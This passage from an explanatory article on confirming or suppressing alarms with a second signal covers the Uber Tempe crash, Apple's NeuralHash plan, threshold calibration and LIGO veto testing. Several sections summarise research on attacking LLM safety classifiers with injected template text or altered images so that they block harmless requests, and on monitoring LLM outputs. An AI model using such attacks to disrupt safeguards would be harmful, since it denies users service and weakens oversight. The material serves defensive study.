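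For alarms that a working second signal contradicts, the figure was about 1,030, ten times as many. If a miss is between 105 and 1,030 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should therefore suppress contradicted alarms but keep those with no second signal. A program that stores a missing reading as "no danger" can't tell the two apart. In the weighted sum of verdicts, a missing report should add nothing, whereas a report of no danger subtracts 2.28.

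These figures are for a signal that goes missing at random, but the danger itself may cause the loss. A collapsing patient can pull off a finger clip, and a fire can burn through a cable. If the signal were missing for 20% of true alarms and 5% of false ones, its absence would have a likelihood ratio of 4, and keeping those alarms would add only 26 false alarms per danger caught.

A long outage calls for a different plan, because letting every alarm stand would give staff 10,094 alarms instead of 286 if the second signal failed completely. The operator could raise the primary classifier's threshold until the signal returned. In the normal model, this could keep 81 true alarms while letting through 1,000 false ones.

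### Checking that the second signal works

To tell a silent channel from a dead one, the system needs a health check, which tests whether the second signal could have detected the danger at the time of the alarm. Checking that data are arriving isn't enough. The two frozen sensors on the XL Airways aircraft kept sending plausible angles, and only their failure to change gave them away. A useful health check therefore asks several things:

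- Did the latest reading arrive recently enough to cover the alarm?
- Is the reading physically possible, and does it vary as a live signal should?
- Does the channel respond to a test input with a known answer?
- Is the sensor observing the right patient, place or conversation?

Signal-quality scores in hospital monitors cover part of this list. For a learned model, a common check is whether the input resembles the training data. But Ferreira and colleagues point out that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous, so they recommend judging a model's monitor by how well it detects wrong predictions.

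The interval between tests limits how much they help. If a channel breaks once every 100 days on average and the operator tests it once a day, each fault goes unnoticed for about half a day on average, so the channel is broken without the operator knowing about 0.5% of the time. Testing the channel when an alarm arrives avoids this gap if the test is fast enough.

Health checks make errors too, missing some outages and declaring some working channels broken. In the example with 5% of signals missing, if a health check recognised nine in ten outages and the operator let the affected alarms stand, the number of true alarms lost to outages would fall from 4.75 to about 0.5. If the check also declared a working channel broken 1% of the time, about 93 more false alarms would get through.

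### One second of verification in Tempe

A second signal can work perfectly and still arrive too late. On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes driving software designed to wait before responding to an emergency.

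The software counted a situation as an emergency if it required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it held back the braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second it verified the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator in the driver's seat could take over. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

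| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | 44.6 to 44.8 | The classification switches between "other" and "vehicle", then becomes "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The software predicts that she is partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | It recognises an imminent collision and starts the one-second delay |
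| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Removing the delay alone would have changed little. The software was designed not to brake hard if the permitted braking couldn't prevent the collision, even though hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact. Based on a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. If it had immediately braked as hard as its limits allowed, it would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph, because the braking could build up only slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber permitted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. At that rate it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, so removing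 the one-second delay would have helped most if the limits on braking had also been removed.

The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying a manoeuvre can be reasonable in software under development, but found that this delay, combined with the software's failure to soften an unavoidable impact, made testing on public roads riskier. It attributed the crash mainly to the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked back at the road only about a second before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak supervision of operators. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests.

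Uber had already removed other checks. Five months before the crash, it had begun testing with one operator per car instead of two. It had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming its sensors worked ideally. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

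The software thus depended on a person who wasn't watching the road, and nothing in the car checked whether she was. A camera recorded her, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. Uber later added a check on this human second signal, a system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

Uber also phased out the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms. That result may not hold at the speed of the crash, because Uber had reduced its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. Better detection saved much more time than removing the delay did. The earlier software had discarded its record of the woman's movements whenever it reclassified her, and it didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised her 4.5 seconds before the original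 moment of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it.

The time available for a check is the time until the harm minus the time needed to prevent it. Stopping from 44 mph takes 2.1 seconds at full braking, so there is time for a one-second check only if the software detects the danger at least 3.1 seconds before impact. With less time, the system can start a mild response, such as an alert and light braking, while it checks. Delay is much less of a problem when the system can pause the danger during the check. For example, a filter can hold a language model's answer so that no harmful text reaches the user, but a moving car keeps approaching the pedestrian.

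### Attacks that silence alarms and attacks that cause them

Attackers can try to silence a true alarm or cause a false one, and a rule that protects well against one is weak against the other. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of silencing each signal, independently. The attacker can defeat a confirmation rule by silencing either signal, so the attack succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. The attacker must silence both signals to defeat an either-one rule, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the attacker instead has an independent 10% chance of making each signal falsely indicate danger, the probability of causing a false alarm is 1% under the confirmation rule and 19% under the either-one rule.

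| Alarm if danger is indicated by | Attacker silences a true alarm | Attacker causes a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The primary classifier alone | 10% | 10% |
| Both signals | 19% | 1% |
| Either signal | 1% | 19% |
| At least two of three signals | 2.8% | 2.8% |

An operator can also use different rules for different responses. A car could brake gently if either signal indicates danger and brake hard only if both do. An attacker would then have a 1% chance of preventing all braking when the danger is real and a 1% chance of causing needless hard braking. But the attacker would still have a 19% chance of preventing hard braking when it was needed.

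The 1% figures hold only if the two signals fail independently. If one misleading input affects both, as happened to some of Zanolini's payment monitors, every figure for two signals becomes 10%. Attackers who can retry have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 independent attempts at 1% each, so the system should also respond to repeated failures from the same source. Attackers also rarely choose a signal at random. Under a confirmation rule, they can concentrate on whichever signal is easiest to silence, so adding a weak second signal may leave the system less secure than the primary classifier alone.

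Attackers may not have to falsify the second signal if they can disconnect it. The effect depends on how the system handles alarms when that signal is missing. If it suppresses unconfirmed alarms, disconnection suppresses all of them, and if it keeps them, all the false alarms that the second signal would have filtered out return. An unexplained loss of the second signal should therefore trigger its own investigation, however the system handles the individual alarms.

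### Apple's second image hash

Apple designed a second signal specifically to reject deliberately produced false matches. Apple (2021) described a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. The plan relied on perceptual hashes, short codes that are meant to stay the same when someone resizes or recompresses an image. It would have worked as follows:

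1. The phone computes a hash of each photo it uploads, using an algorithm called NeuralHash, and compares it with an encrypted list of hashes of known abuse images. Neither the phone nor Apple learns the result for a single photo.
2. Once an account exceeds a threshold, initially 30 matches, Apple's servers can decrypt low-resolution versions of the matching photos.
3. The servers compare these versions with the known images using a second, independent hash.
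4. If the second hash confirms the match, human reviewers examine the photos. Only they can disable the account and report it.

In Apple's test on 100 million ordinary photos, NeuralHash produced three false matches. Apple assumed a much worse rate of one in a million and chose the threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. But this calculation covers only accidental matches. An attacker could alter harmless pictures to match the list, then send a victim enough of them to exceed the threshold.

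Outsiders could study NeuralHash because it ran on people's phones. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reports that one person extracted the algorithm and another soon produced two different images with the same hash. Apple replied that this wasn't the final version and that a second, private hashing algorithm on its servers would check any matches. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, Apple hadn't mentioned the second hash in its first announcement. To cause a false report, an attacker would have had to fool the second hash without examining it, and then fool the reviewers. As in any cascade, though, the later checks couldn't have caught an abuse image altered so that NeuralHash no longer recognised it.

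Accidental matches may also have been a bigger problem than Apple's figures imply. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, tested NeuralHash on about 200,000 unaltered portraits of celebrities and found different faces with identical hashes. Apple reproduced their results. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that in a set of one million such portraits, about 0.06% would share a hash with a different picture. If Apple's list had contained a million hashes and produced matches at the same rate, an account with 50,000 portraits would have had about 30 false matches, enough to reach the threshold.

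That is a pessimistic scenario, because celebrity portraits may not represent either abuse images or ordinary photo collections. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that the threshold and the further checks could greatly reduce false reports. The second hash would remove these accidental matches only if it didn't match the same pairs of faces. In their tests, PhotoDNA, a widely used Microsoft hash built on different principles, also gave very similar codes to some pairs of different faces.

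Apple dropped the plan over privacy and security concerns, not because the second hash had failed. It postponed the plan in September 2021 after widespread criticism, including a petition with more than 60,000 signatures delivered by the digital-rights group EFF, and cancelled it in December 2022. Apple gave its reasons only in 2023, in reply to a child-safety group, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023). IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023) reports Apple's view that scanning could give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit and could lead to bulk surveillance and demands to search other encrypted messages. These objections concern the scanning itself, so a more accurate cross-check would not have answered them. Because the system never went into operation, it provides no evidence of how many forged matches the second hash would have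 rejected.

### Blocking users with false alarms

An attacker can deny people a service by causing false alarms, if the safeguard blocks every request it flags. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this attack on models that screen requests to a language model. They assumed that an attacker had secretly added a short text to the template that a user's software applies to every request, for example by exploiting a flaw in that software. Texts of about 30 characters, with no obvious harmful meaning, made Meta's safeguard model Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of harmless requests. Tampering with a model's training data could also make it refuse harmless requests.

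Texts developed against Llama Guard 3 also caused refusals for 66% of requests to Llama Guard 2, a similar model, but only 0.7% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a very different one. If a request were blocked only when both Llama Guard 3 and a second model flagged it, the attack could block at most 66% of requests with Llama Guard 2 as the second model, and at most 0.7% with GPT-4o.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found an even clearer difference between safeguards that check images together with text. In their scenario, an attacker publishes slightly altered pictures that look ordinary, and people include them in their requests without knowing they were altered. With the larger of two alterations, the targeted safeguard blocked 76% to 86% of these requests, depending on the safeguard and the set of pictures. The same pictures set off the other safeguards less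 than 4% of the time, probably because those models use different internal representations of images. The attacker could usually also choose the supposed offence, such as violence or sexual content, so a false alarm could damage a user's reputation as well as block a request.

These results favour a second safeguard with a different design, but the attackers in both studies designed each text or picture to fool one model. Someone who knew both safeguards could try to fool them together. Requiring both to flag a request before blocking it also makes it easier to get harmful requests through.

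Simpler defences did less well. Shi and colleagues tried compressing or blurring the pictures before they reached the safeguard, which reduced the attack's success from 78% to between 61% and 71%. Zhang and colleagues tested two defences for text, one of which makes random changes to each request. Both weakened the attack, but even without an attack, the safeguard then caught fewer than 30% of the unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of the safe ones. Zhang and colleagues instead recommend protecting the user's software against tampering and, if many requests fail, manually inspecting everything that happens to a request on its way to the model.

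False alarms can also overwhelm reviewers. Suppose the million cases arrive in one day and reviewers can handle 500 alarms. They normally receive 286, including 85.5 true ones. If an attacker adds 5,000 false alarms that pass the automatic check, and reviewers pick alarms at random, they will reach only about eight of the true ones. Grouping alarms by source and reviewing a sample from each group would leave more time for the rest. But if the system suppressed everything from a noisy source, an attacker could raise false alarms from one source until it was suppressed, then carry out the real attack from there.

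## Setting the thresholds and measuring what was suppressed

An operator who suppresses alarms has to decide how many true alarms they can tolerate losing, and then find out how many they lose. The loss depends on both signals' thresholds, and it is hard to measure because people rarely look at an alarm once the system has suppressed it.

### Choosing both thresholds together

The operator can set a minimum, such as catching at least 90% of dangers, and choose the thresholds that meet it with the fewest false alarms. Alternatively, the operator can decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss (the hospital challenge's score used five) and minimise the total harm. Both methods need labelled cases that were not used to train either signal. A program records both scores for each case, tries many pairs of thresholds, and counts the misses and false alarms for each pair. Because both scores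 come from the same cases, the counts include the effect of any shared errors.

Setting each threshold separately gives a worse result than setting them together. The table applies the normal model to the running example, with independent signals, a confirmation rule and each miss counted as 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

| How the operator sets the thresholds | Dangers caught (of 100) | False alarms | Total harm, in false alarms |
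|---|---|---|---|
| Primary classifier only, no second signal | 80 | 830 | 2,880 |
| Each threshold as if the other signal didn't exist | 49 | 1 | 5,110 |
| Primary classifier alone first, then the best second threshold to go with it | 79 | 133 | 2,260 |
| Thresholds used so far in the running example | 85.5 | 200 | 1,650 |
| Both together | 90 | 416 | 1,420 |

If the operator sets each signal's threshold strictly enough to control false alarms alone, requiring both signals to agree misses half the dangers, and the operator would do better without the second signal. Tuning the second threshold to suit the first helps, but it can't recover the dangers that a strict primary classifier has missed. The best pair of thresholds is much looser, with false-alarm rates of 0.008 for the primary classifier and 0.053 for the second signal, compared with about 0.001 for each when tuned alone.

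At the best pair, the scores exactly at the two thresholds have these likelihood ratios:

ratio at the primary threshold = K × (second signal's false-alarm rate / second signal's sensitivity)

ratio at the second threshold = K × (primary classifier's false-alarm rate / primary classifier's sensitivity)

K is the prior odds against danger divided by the cost ratio, here 9,999 / 100, or about 100. A primary classifier working alone should raise an alarm only when the likelihood ratio exceeds K. If a second signal removes about 95% of its false alarms, the classifier can raise an alarm at a likelihood ratio of about 5.6. Each signal's threshold depends on the other's, so the two must be solved for together. *Distributed Detection Fusion via Monte Carlo Importance Sampling* (2016) describes the same difficulty in sensor networks, where the best thresholds come from a set of coupled equations.

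Minimizing false alarms while catching at least 90 dangers gives the same pair of thresholds. A limit on misses therefore implies a relative weight for misses and false alarms, even if the operator never chose one. At this limit, catching one more danger would add about 100 false alarms.

*CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies a cascade that sorts documents. A small language model first scores extracts from each document, then scores the whole document if the first score is inconclusive, and an expensive model decides the cases that remain. Changing the first threshold changes how many documents reach the next stage and which ones, so the best second threshold changes too. *CascadeFilter* therefore compares up to 2,048 pairs of thresholds. This takes little computing because the small model's scores don't change, so the program only has to recount the results for each pair.

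A hospital may not be able to adjust both thresholds. Medical statisticians sometimes draw a "maximum ROC" curve, which uses the pair of thresholds with the highest joint sensitivity at each false-alarm rate. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, point out that choosing both thresholds this way is impossible with many commercial AI products and with human radiologists. If the AI has a fixed threshold and clears some patients before a radiologist sees them, the hospital can only choose how best to respond to the remaining cases.

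### A guarantee for new cases

A threshold that lost 1% of true alarms on the held-out cases may lose more on new ones. Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold whose expected loss on new cases stays below a set limit. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to a monitor that checks a language model's output as the model writes. Another model, the verifier, estimates after each step how likely the output is to be safe, and the monitor raises an alarm if this estimate falls below a threshold. To limit misses, the researchers run the monitor on n unsafe outputs and pick the lowest threshold that satisfies

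n / (n + 1) × (share of the n missed) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ limit

For suppression, the n cases are labelled true alarms from the primary classifier, and the condition becomes

(true alarms suppressed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

The added 1 accounts for the next true alarm. *CORA* (2026), which uses the method to stop harmful actions by AI agents on phones, includes a short proof. Counting the next alarm as lost gives the highest possible average loss over all n + 1 alarms, and the threshold keeps even that average within the limit. If the next alarm comes from the same source as the others, it is no more likely to be lost than any of them, so its chance of being lost is also within the limit.

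This guarantee is an average over the calibration sets the operator might have collected, so one unlucky set can produce a threshold whose loss exceeds the limit. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version, which calculates an upper confidence bound on the loss at each threshold and accepts a threshold only if the bound is within the limit. With 95% confidence, at most one calibration set in 20 would lead to an excessive loss. The stricter version produces a more cautious threshold and usually needs more calibration data.

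Most of Schirmer and colleagues' experiments limit false alarms rather than misses. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of a set of mathematics problems and Mistral 7B solved 26%, while a verifier scored each step. Both versions of the method kept false alarms within the limit and flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. A method that trains a separate model for each step caught more wrong solutions, but much later, and one variant exceeded its false-alarm limit at two settings. When Schirmer and colleagues limited misses on the same problems, the misses also stayed within the limit, but strict limits produced many false alarms.

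The guarantee limits false alarms, but the detection rate depends on the quality of the signal. A verifier trained specifically to detect harmful answers caught nearly all of them. A general-purpose safeguard never reached 80% detection on conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into misbehaving. Replacing the mathematics verifier with the model's own confidence in its words removed the need for a second model, but it cut detection from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm limit of about 30%.

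The simple formula works for one threshold because loosening that threshold can only reduce the loss. Searching over pairs of thresholds is riskier, because the pair that looks best among thousands may have done well on the calibration cases by chance. *CARE* (2026), a safety check for medical summaries, uses the formula for a control with one setting and a sequence of statistical tests for a control with two.

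He et al. also use such a sequence. They fix the list of pairs before looking at the labels. For each first threshold, they test the second thresholds from most to least cautious and stop at the first that fails. They then choose the cheapest of the pairs that passed. The procedure can't approve any unacceptable pair in a sequence without first approving the most cautious unacceptable one, so only one mistake per sequence matters. The researchers can therefore divide a permitted 5% chance of failure among 32 sequences instead of 2,048 pairs. Their guarantee covers agreement with the expensive model, which can itself be wrong.

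### How many true alarms the guarantee needs

With a limit of 1%, the condition for suppression requires at least 99 labelled true alarms, even if the second signal suppresses none of them, because (0 + 1) / (99 + 1) is exactly 1%. If it suppresses one of them, the operator needs 199. The primary classifier in the running example produces 95 true alarms per million cases, so collecting 99 takes just over a million cases. Someone has to investigate about 10,500 alarms to find them.

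Even then, the guarantee holds only on average. If the operator sets the threshold as strictly as the 99 alarms allow, the real loss exceeds 1% in about 37% of calibration sets (0.99 to the power of 99). Reducing this risk to 5% takes 299 true alarms with none suppressed, which means investigating nearly 32,000 alarms. With a looser limit of 10%, the threshold may suppress up to eight of 95 true alarms.

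Aboukhalil and colleagues' hospital data contain only about 54 true asystole alarms. Their pressure check suppressed none of them, but even if they had used all 54 for calibration, the lowest limit they could have guaranteed on the chance of suppressing a true asystole alarm would have been 1 in 55, or 1.8%.

A guarantee for all alarms together can hide large losses in one type. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, calibrated two public camera detectors on 4,306 images, repeatedly setting the threshold on half of them and testing it on the other half. At a common fixed threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. Calibrated thresholds kept the average miss rate within limits of 10%, 5% and 1%. But at the 5% limit, both detectors missed more than 8% of the images that showed only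 smoke. They met the limit overall because they caught nearly every image with both smoke and fire. Faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so the smoke-only images are the most important for an early-warning system to catch. An operator can set a separate limit for each type of danger, but then needs 99 true alarms of each type to guarantee a 1% limit.

Strict limits also bring back false alarms. The false-alarm rate was between 1.2% and 3.0% at the 5% limit but between 6.7% and 21.9% at the 1% limit, depending on the detector and how Sandireddy combined its detections into a score. In some images of a tiny, distant fire or a faint plume, the detector found nothing and gave a score of zero, so no useful threshold can catch those fires.

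All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. An attacker who studies the filter breaks this assumption by designing new attacks to differ from the old ones. The assumption also fails if many of the calibration alarms come from a few patients and the next alarm comes from someone else.

### Losses that nobody investigates

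Verification bias is the error that arises when a test's result determines which cases people check. In the running example, people investigate the 286 alarms that survive and find that 85.5 are true. They never see the 9,808 suppressed alarms, of which 9.5 are true. The only true alarms they know about are the ones the second signal confirmed, so it seems to have confirmed every true alarm, and it would still seem so if the threshold had suppressed half of them.

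Fanshawe and colleagues show that when an earlier result determines which patients take a medical test, accuracy estimates that ignore this selection are usually biased. The size of the bias depends on how common the disease is and how strongly the tests are correlated. Retraining can make matters worse if the operator uses past verdicts as training labels and counts suppressed alarms as harmless, because the next version learns to repeat the second signal's mistakes.

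The remedy is to audit a random sample of suppressed alarms. In the running example, only 0.097% of them are true, so most small audits will find none. If a share p of suppressed alarms are true, the chance that n audited alarms are all false is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% shows that when an audit finds no true alarms, p is at most about 3 / n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

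To show that the share is no higher than 0.097%, the operator needs to audit about 3,100 cases and find no true alarms. If the share were exactly 0.097%, an audit of that size would find three on average.

| Audits that find no true alarm | Upper limit on the share that are true | Upper limit on true alarms lost among 9,808 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 98 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 29 |
| 3,100 | 0.097% | 9.5 |
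| 31,000 | 0.0097% | 0.95 |

An audit of 300 suppressed alarms is useless here, because its upper limit of 98 lost true alarms is more than the 95 that the primary classifier raised. A clean audit of 3,100 is still consistent with losing one true alarm in ten. Showing that the loss is below 1% would take a clean audit of 31,000, over three times the number of suppressed alarms from a million cases.

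These numbers are also correct only if auditors recognise every true alarm. If they miss 30%, as the volunteers looking for rare tools in luggage did, the operator needs about 4,400 audits instead of 3,100. Auditors might miss fewer if the operator mixed known true alarms into their sample, which would make true alarms less rare and show how many the auditors miss.

The operator can save work by auditing the most suspicious alarms at a higher rate than the rest. For example, the operator could audit the 1,000 suppressed alarms with the highest combined scores and one in ten of the others, for a total of about 1,900 audits. Each true alarm found in the one-in-ten sample then counts as ten in the estimate. This works well if most of the suppressed true alarms have high scores. But auditing only the high scores would miss true alarms that both signals scored low.

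### Estimating how many dangers there were

Auditing suppressed alarms can't reveal the dangers that the primary classifier missed. If two detectors run on every case, capture-recapture can estimate how many it missed. Biologists use this method to count animals by catching and marking some, releasing them, and later checking what share of a second catch is marked.

In the running example, the primary classifier finds 95 true cases and the second signal finds 90, with 85.5 in common. The primary classifier thus found 85.5 of the 90 that the second signal found, or 95%. If it found the same share of all dangers, then

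total = 95 × 90 / 85.5 = 100

The two detectors found 99.5 different dangers between them, so both missed about half a danger. *Hepatitis A surveillance* estimates the number of infections from two reporting systems, using a version of this formula corrected for small samples. With the counts above, that version also gives 100, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5 to 101.5.

The interval accounts only for chance variation and assumes that the detectors find dangers independently. If each detector is more likely to find dangers that the other finds, the overlap is larger and the estimated total is too low. Suppose the second signal detects 90 dangers, all of which the primary classifier also detects. The formula then gives 95 × 90 / 90 = 95, as if the primary classifier had missed none, when it actually missed five. Dangers that neither detector can recognise don't affect the estimate.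 Adding 50 of them to the original 100 would leave all three counts unchanged, so the estimate would still be 100 instead of 150.

Such dependence is common in the health records to which epidemiologists apply the method. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the hospital doctors who record a diagnosis are often also responsible for reporting it to the other sources. It recommends at least three sources, because dependence can't be detected with only two. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes a similar link in Norway, where the doctor who examines the body may record a death as work-related after learning from the police or the labour inspectorate that it was.

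The operator of an alarm system could use complaints or incident reports as a third source. The operator can then check whether the second signal caught a larger share of the reported dangers that the primary classifier caught than of those it missed. A third source helps less if it tends to miss the same dangers as the detectors, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

The method also fails in an ordinary cascade, because all 85.5 dangers that the second signal finds are already among the primary classifier's 95, so the formula would again give 95. Running both detectors on everything avoids this, but someone then has to investigate the roughly 29,900 cases that at least one of them flags. An operator could do this for a random sample instead, although the sample would still have to be large to contain many dangers.

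### Planting known dangers

Instead of waiting for rare dangers, the operator can plant artificial ones and count how many alarms survive. For example, a company could send known jailbreaks through its live filter. If it planted 300 dangers and lost none, the rule of three would put the loss rate for such dangers at no more than 1%, with 95% confidence. The test covers the whole chain, including dangers that the primary classifier misses and true alarms that people dismiss.

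A planted danger has to affect both signals as a real one would. If an engineer fed a recording of a stopped heart into the ECG channel but left the blood pressure signal from a living patient unchanged, a working pressure check would suppress the alarm, and the test would wrongly count this as a missed danger.

Gravitational-wave observatories have used such tests for many years. Each of the two LIGO detectors in the United States uses lasers to measure tiny changes in the lengths of its two 4-kilometre arms. Distant black hole collisions can cause these changes, but local disturbances can produce similar signals. Each detector therefore has thousands of auxiliary channels that record ground movement, sound, magnetic fields and the state of the instrument. If an auxiliary channel recorded a disturbance at the same time as a candidate signal, researchers may discard, or veto, the candidate.

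If an auxiliary channel also reacts to gravitational waves, a real wave would trigger the veto that discards it. Researchers call such a channel unsafe. They can't identify all unsafe channels by reasoning, because they don't know how most channels respond to movements of the mirrors. Instead, they make hardware injections, in which a laser pushes on a mirror to imitate a passing wave. Because the mirror moves, these injections can reveal unknown connections to auxiliary channels, which adding a simulated signal to the recorded data would not.

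*Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes three sets of 12 loud injections into LIGO's upgraded detectors. For each channel, the team counted the disturbances within a tenth of a second of an injection and compared the count with the number expected by chance. Only channels with an obvious connection to the measurement reacted. For a more recent run, *LIGO Detector Characterization in the Second and Third Parts* (Glanzer, Helmling-Cornell and colleagues, 2026) describes using injections to classify about 5,000 channels as safe or unsafe. A similar test at the Virgo detector in Italy found 69 unsafe channels among about 2,500, according to *Virgo Detector Characterization and Data Quality* (2022).

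*LIGO Detector Characterization in the Second and Third Observing Runs* (2021) reports that several channels in the alignment system at one LIGO site reacted to especially loud injections, although the team had thought these channels were far enough from the main measurement to be safe. Even the loudest injections may have been too weak to expose every unsafe channel. The team suspects that some magnetometers would react to stronger signals because they sit near the electronics that move the mirrors, but it doesn't expect real waves that strong.

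Tests with planted dangers also can't show how a filter handles kinds of danger that nobody planted. *Gravitational wave burst search in the Virgo C7 data* (2008) describes a veto built from the gravitational-wave measurement itself, which would discard real waves with frequencies near 1,111 hertz. None of the planted signals was strong enough in that range to test the veto, so the researchers treated their search as blind between 1,106 and 1,116 hertz. An operator of an alarm filter could likewise list the dangers that its tests don't cover and let alarms for them through.

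People may behave differently when they know about a test. In LIGO's early years, a small team sometimes added simulated signals without telling the other researchers, who had to treat these "blind injections" as possibly real. Biwer and colleagues write that LIGO had no plans to make blind injections again. A hospital or police force would need a reliable way to stop the response to a planted alarm before it harmed anyone or took staff away from a real emergency.

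### Drift and when to recalibrate

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the cases or the signals that makes old measurements unreliable. New cameras, different weather, a software update or a new kind of attack can all cause it. Planted dangers reveal drift much more clearly than alarm counts do. Suppose an update makes the second signal confirm only 50% of true alarms instead of 90%. Out of 50 true alarms from planted dangers, about 25 would survive instead of 45. Over the next million cases, the total number of surviving alarms would fall only from about 286 to 248, which staff could easily mistake for a quiet period.

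The operator should repeat the tests after any change to either signal, the thresholds or the kinds of cases the system handles, and also at regular intervals, because some changes go unnoticed. Glanzer and colleagues report that LIGO repeated its injections routinely during one part of the run and found no significant change in which channels were safe. In contrast, *An Unsupervised Search for Novel Instrumental Glitches in LIGO O4a* (2026) compares every candidate with one fixed calibration set from a run of about eight months, and acknowledges that this ignores slow changes in the background noise.

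Recalibration can also expose mistakes in the original calibration. When LIGO's staff recalibrated their outdoor magnetometers in 2025, the new conversion factors were about 20% lower at one site and 70% to 75% lower at the other. Glanzer and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier calibrations, in which the staff hadn't fully separated the magnetometers from the reference instrument.

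When cases arrive continuously, He and colleagues recommend dividing the stream into periods and calibrating each one on a fresh random sample. Each calibration has its own chance of failure, so with 12 monthly calibrations at 5% each, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 60%. Keeping the yearly chance below 5% means allowing about 0.4% per month, which requires more labelled cases for each calibration.

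In the running example, a new 1% guarantee requires at least 99 true alarms, which take about a million cases to collect. If conditions change faster than those cases arrive, real cases can't supply enough labels. Planted dangers can fill part of the gap, but the guarantee then covers real dangers only as far as they resemble the planted ones. When no pair of thresholds passes the test, He and colleagues' system sends every document to the expensive model. An alarm system in the same position would stop suppressing alarms until it had enough new data. If that would overwhelm the staff, it would suppress only the alarms that the second signal contradicts most strongly.
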